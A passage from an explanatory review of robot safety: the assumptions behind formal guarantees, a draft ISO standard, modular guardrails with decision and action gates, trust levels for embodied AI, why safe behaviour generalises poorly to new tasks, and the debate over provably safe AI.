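The researchers first extracted each guarantee, the assumptions behind it and any statement about what happens if an assumption fails. They tried to write every assumption as a formula. They then gave each assumption at least one of 14 labels, such as "sensing" or "timing", and revised the labels until they no longer overlapped. Finally, they sorted the labels into four groups. They coded 10–20% of the material twice to check for consistency.

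| Group | Share of the 637 labels | An assumption of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | The equations describe the real robot well enough |
| External constraints | 19.0% | Other road users stay within stated limits |
| Physical | 18.7% | The motors can deliver the commanded force |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | Measurements arrive within a stated delay |

Safety is the most common kind of guarantee, with 27% of the guarantee labels. Assumptions about perception make up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind performance guarantees. This is almost the reverse of the seven cases, where guarantees repeatedly fail because the sensors miss a person or car.

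Li and colleagues do give one example of a precise sensing assumption. Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay assumed in a 2021 proof that at most $k$ of any $m$ consecutive measurements are missing. For the factory arm, the assumption could be that the detector misses a person in at most six of any seven consecutive images. The integrator could allow for six misses in a row by increasing the separation distance. The assumption would be false if the detector missed a crouching worker for a whole second.

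The papers also mostly treat the neural network as one more function in the model and rarely state its properties. One such property is the *Lipschitz constant*, the largest change in a function's output per unit of change in its input. If a steering network has a constant of 2 degrees per metre, an error of 0.1 m in its position input changes the steering by at most 0.2 degrees.

Many of the safety guarantees hold only from certain starting states, which is easy to overlook because a robot can leave those states without doing anything wrong. Suppose a car cuts in 30 m ahead of the following car from the earlier example, with both at 20 m/s. The proof no longer covers the follower, because it requires a gap of 56.5 m. If the car in front immediately brakes at 8 m/s², the follower will hit it even without accelerating first, assuming the follower responds after 1 s and brakes at 4 m/s².

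Li and colleagues ask researchers to report four things:

1. Whether the guarantee depends on the starting state. If it does, they should describe the size and shape of the permitted set and how the result changes with its size.
2. The conditions on sensing and perception, such as bounds on noise, dropouts and delay or a minimum detection rate, and what happens when these are relaxed.
3. Measurable properties of the neural network, such as its Lipschitz constant or calibration error. Benchmarks should include variants in which only the network changes.
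4. Each source of randomness and the risk accepted for it, in the two-level form that separates the robot's runs from the data collected.

A standard could require all four from every manufacturer. They would help least with networks that process camera images, because a Lipschitz constant limits the effect of small pixel changes, and snow on a taxiway changes the image too much for that limit to be of more than little use.

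The percentages need some caution. The broadest label, for how a paper represents its system, accounts for 35.5% of the total and may include some assumptions that are really about sensing or neural networks. The sample consists of papers with explicit guarantees, which probably over-represents modelling and under-represents perception, and it excludes research on how people and machines interact. A paper may also omit an assumption because of a page limit, and engineers who deploy robots may check their sensors much more carefully than the papers suggest.

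### A common standard for robots that have none

ISO is drafting a standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (number 25874), on what industrial and service robots have in common. It is a type B1 standard, so it would apply across many kinds of machine. It is at an early stage. The Serbian standards body, ISS, lists a second working draft in April 2026, and the comment period has since closed.

The scope is narrow for a common standard. It excludes robots covered by ISO 10218 or ISO 13482, as well as airborne, medical and military robots, commercial floor cleaners and anything that carries people. That rules out the factory arm, the cars and the aircraft, and probably the household arm. The humanoid is due to get its own type C standard, which could also cover the four-legged robot in a factory.

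The draft would therefore mainly give makers a common set of requirements to start from until their machine has its own type C standard. According to the original proposal, BSI's *Safety requirements common to industrial and service robotics*, the existing standards leave gaps and partly overlap, which confuses makers of new kinds of robots, and further type C standards are expected to follow. The published scope gives no numerical limits and doesn't mention learned components, so makers would presumably still have to work out most of the values in this section's first table.

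### Guardrails with common roles

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, look for common ground in the robot's software instead. They write about robots that use *foundation models*, large networks trained on broad data, to perceive, plan or act. They distinguish three kinds of safety:

- *Action safety* means that the robot's movements stay within physical limits.
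- *Decision safety* means that a plan makes sense in context. A robot shouldn't put a soft toy on a hot stove, however gently it does so.
- *Human-centred safety* means that people find the robot predictable and can trust it over time.

No single mechanism covers all three, because a collision filter can't recognise that handing someone a knife may be dangerous, and a language model that reviews plans is too slow to stop a swinging arm. Kim and colleagues propose a set of monitors and two gates. A *decision gate* can reject a plan before the robot starts, and an *action gate* can change any command just before it reaches the motors. This extends the monitor, switch and fallback of run-time assurance to harms that depend on meaning.

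In the main example, a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan, and the robot would stop, still holding the pan. In the proposed design, the monitor defines a region around the child that the robot must not enter. The region extends 1.0 m because the pan is hot, compared with 0.3 m for an ordinary collision risk. The action gate then slows the robot and directs it to a worktop further away. If the only free worktop is 0.6 m from the child, it lies inside the region, so the decision gate has to reject the plan or ask a person.

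Many robots could share the same roles for their parts and the same format for the messages between them. Kim and colleagues call for standard interfaces, and the pan example shows why the format matters. An action gate can steer around a region, but a danger score of 0.7 gives it no direction to move in. The stopping distance, reach and joint limits inside the action gate are still specific to one robot, and somebody has to justify the 1.0 m.

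The design also needs the independence assumption. Suppose a planner proposes a dangerous plan in one of 1,000 tasks and a second model misses 10% of dangerous plans. If their errors are independent, one dangerous plan gets through in 10,000 tasks. If half of the dangerous plans come from a misconception that both models share, 5.5 get through. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models from different companies may share training data, and that a large model may take too long to judge a plan. They show convincingly that each simpler design leaves a gap, but report no experiments testing whether their own design closes these gaps.

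### Grading the claim

A buyer might prefer a single grade to a list of assumptions. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes six levels for robots and other physical AI systems.

| Level | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| T0 | No claim, whatever the demonstrations look like |
| T1 | Narrow, predefined behaviour within physical limits, under constant supervision |
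| T2 | Selected skills, with monitoring and a person ready to step in |
| T3 | A complete task under validated conditions, including recovery from specified faults |
| T4 | Several tasks in a validated domain, with no need for immediate human help after foreseeable failures |
| T5 | Continued trust as tasks, software and conditions change, through repeated reassessment |

An assessor looks at the robot's capability, safety and engineering, the evidence, and how the operator manages the robot in use. The weakest safety-critical area limits the level, so a humanoid with excellent hardware but a record of 20 runs would get only the level that 20 runs can support. The level applies to one system doing one kind of task in one setting, so the same robot may be at T3 in a warehouse and T0 in a kitchen. It can also drop a level after a software update.

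The areas of assessment and the rule about the weakest one could apply to every robot, but the thresholds could not, and Yang and colleagues leave them to future profiles for each field. They describe the levels as an aid to analysis, not a certification scheme. The levels are therefore much less informative than the performance levels for machinery, where PL d stands for a failure rate. Without thresholds, two assessors could grade the same factory cell quite differently. For example, Yang and colleagues illustrate T1 with a guarded industrial sequence, but add that a narrow industrial system could reach T4 if it is thoroughly validated.

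### Safe behaviour on new tasks

Household robots will get tasks that nobody tested, so it matters whether safe behaviour carries over to new tasks. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that safe behaviour carries over less well than the ability to do the task. They compared controllers that imitate a teacher who ignores safety with controllers that imitate one who respects it. They trained each controller on some tasks and tested it on new ones.

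If a drone is flying to a point behind a pillar, moving that point 20 cm to the right hardly changes the direct route, but it may switch the safe route from the pillar's left side to its right. A controller that has practised flying to some targets can estimate the direct routes to targets between them. The safe routes are harder to estimate because they can change abruptly.

The theory covers a much simpler system, whose state $x$ changes according to

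$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + D w_t.$$

Here $u_t$ is the command, $w_t$ is a disturbance, and $A$, $B$ and $D$ are fixed matrices. Each task is a matrix $Q$ that sets the penalty for each deviation in the state $x_t$, and the best controller for that task has the form $u_t = K(Q)\,x_t$. The unsafe version of $K$ performs best on average, and the safe version performs best against the worst disturbance of limited total size.

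The proof compares the Lipschitz constants of the two versions, which measure how sharply the right controller changes as the task changes:

$$\frac{\text{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}})}{\text{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}})} \ge \frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\,\big(2 + 4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|\big)}.$$

$R$ sets the penalty on the commands, and $\alpha$, at most 1, measures how well the extremes of $A$, $B$ and $R$ line up. $\|A\|$ is the largest factor by which the state can change in one step without control or disturbances. If the other quantities are all 1, the bound is $1/(6\|A\|)$. With $\|A\|$ at 0.05, the safe controller changes at least 3.3 times as sharply as the unsafe one. With $\|A\|$ at 0.25, the bound is 0.67, which doesn't show that it changes more sharply.

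The bound can be arbitrarily large, as Slutzky and colleagues stress, but it exceeds 10 only when $\|A\|$ is below 0.05, which means that any deviation shrinks by over 95% in each step without any control. Few robots behave like that. An uncontrolled cart stays where it is, and an uncontrolled humanoid leans further and further, so the theorem covers neither. The proof also requires the matrices to be symmetric and to commute. In random simulated systems that broke the theorem's conditions, the safe controller still consistently had the larger Lipschitz constant.

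The experiments include cases that the theory does not cover. The errors in the table measure how far a controller's actions were from its teacher's, so they can be compared only within the same setting.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on practised tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| | Avoids danger zones | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| | Withstands disturbances | 0.71 | 194.2 |
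| Language model handling customer records | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| | Follows safety rules | 16.5 | 25.9 |

On new tasks, the drone's errors were six to eight times as large with a safe teacher. These errors don't measure how often it would have crashed, because a drone can leave its teacher's route and still avoid every obstacle. Slutzky and colleagues considered only robots that learn by imitation, not by trial and error.

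If the result holds for real robots, a standard set of test tasks would be weaker evidence of safety than of competence. The result also gives makers a reason to keep safety separate from the task. The four-legged robot's safe set does not depend on its target direction, so its filter does not need retraining when the goal changes. That separation is harder in a kitchen, where harm can depend on what the robot serves and to whom.

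### How much weight a proof can bear

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of powerful AI systems in general should supply quantitative safety guarantees. Each guarantee needs a *world model*, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification*, which defines acceptable effects, and a *verifier*, which checks that the system meets the specification in the model. For a robot braking before a wall, these are the equations of motion, the rule against touching the wall and a theorem prover.

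"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0, where there is no world model, to level 5, where the property holds in every possible world. Hand-written models of well-understood machines rank near the top. The network that generated taxiway pictures would be at level 1 because it is a trained black-box simulator. Two equally rigorous proofs can deserve very different amounts of trust if they rely on world models at different levels.

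Andrew Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proofs did not cover the parachute, the terrain or a defective transistor. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%. Dickson adds that even a perfect model needs data that nobody can collect about the current state of the world.

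Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. Part of their answer is to include the model's own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a property proved for $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. This is correct, but $\varepsilon$ has to be very small, and its value has to be justified. At 20 steps a second, an error probability of one in a million per step guarantees the property with a probability of only 56% over an eight-hour shift.

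They also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model merely makes them explicit. This is largely right, but some assumptions are much easier to defend than others. For example, counting a kitchen robot's failures supports only a weak claim, but it needs just trials that represent normal use, not a model of the kitchen.

Steve Omohundro, one of the co-authors, gave a more practical answer in a comment on Dickson's essay. He argued that engineers should design systems whose safety can be verified, instead of trying to verify whatever they have built. Robot makers already do this. For example, they can put a fence around a humanoid and do a calculation about the fence instead of a proof about the robot's balance and perception. Omohundro also argued that physicists know the laws behind everyday events and that AI would soon make proofs easy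 to produce. AI has since become very good at proving theorems, but neither this nor knowing the physics helps much on an icy road, where a car's braking distance is uncertain because nobody has measured the ice under each tyre.

A smaller dispute concerned *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, which argues that verified software, known sensor failure rates and the RSS rules could together make a car provably safe, meaning that it doesn't cause accidents. One commenter objected that the road might be slippery or the software might misread its layout. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich objected that safety in an open world can't be proved at all, because a system would need perfect knowledge of what it doesn't know. He made the most useful suggestion, which was to use the name "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning safety that is proved except for what it assumes,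 and to measure progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. The essay's author agreed and changed the title.

The robot at the wall shows the trade-off in weakening an assumption. If its maker assumes braking of at least 0.5 m/s² instead of 1 m/s², the guarantee covers the wet floor where the original assumption failed, but the required distance nearly doubles, from 0.61 m to 1.16 m. A buyer can weigh the wider coverage against the longer distance.

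Other changes are harder to assess because they replace one assumption with another. The four-legged robot's network removed the need to solve the safety game again in every room, but added the assumption that real rooms resemble the simulated ones. Without a common scale for comparing assumptions, we cannot tell whether this change reduced how much must be assumed overall.

The measure also leaves out assumptions that nobody has written down. Waymo's taxis had always depended on correct answers from their remote assistants, so adding this assumption to a safety case would make the list longer without making the cars less safe. Once it is listed, the company can measure how often the assistants answer incorrectly.
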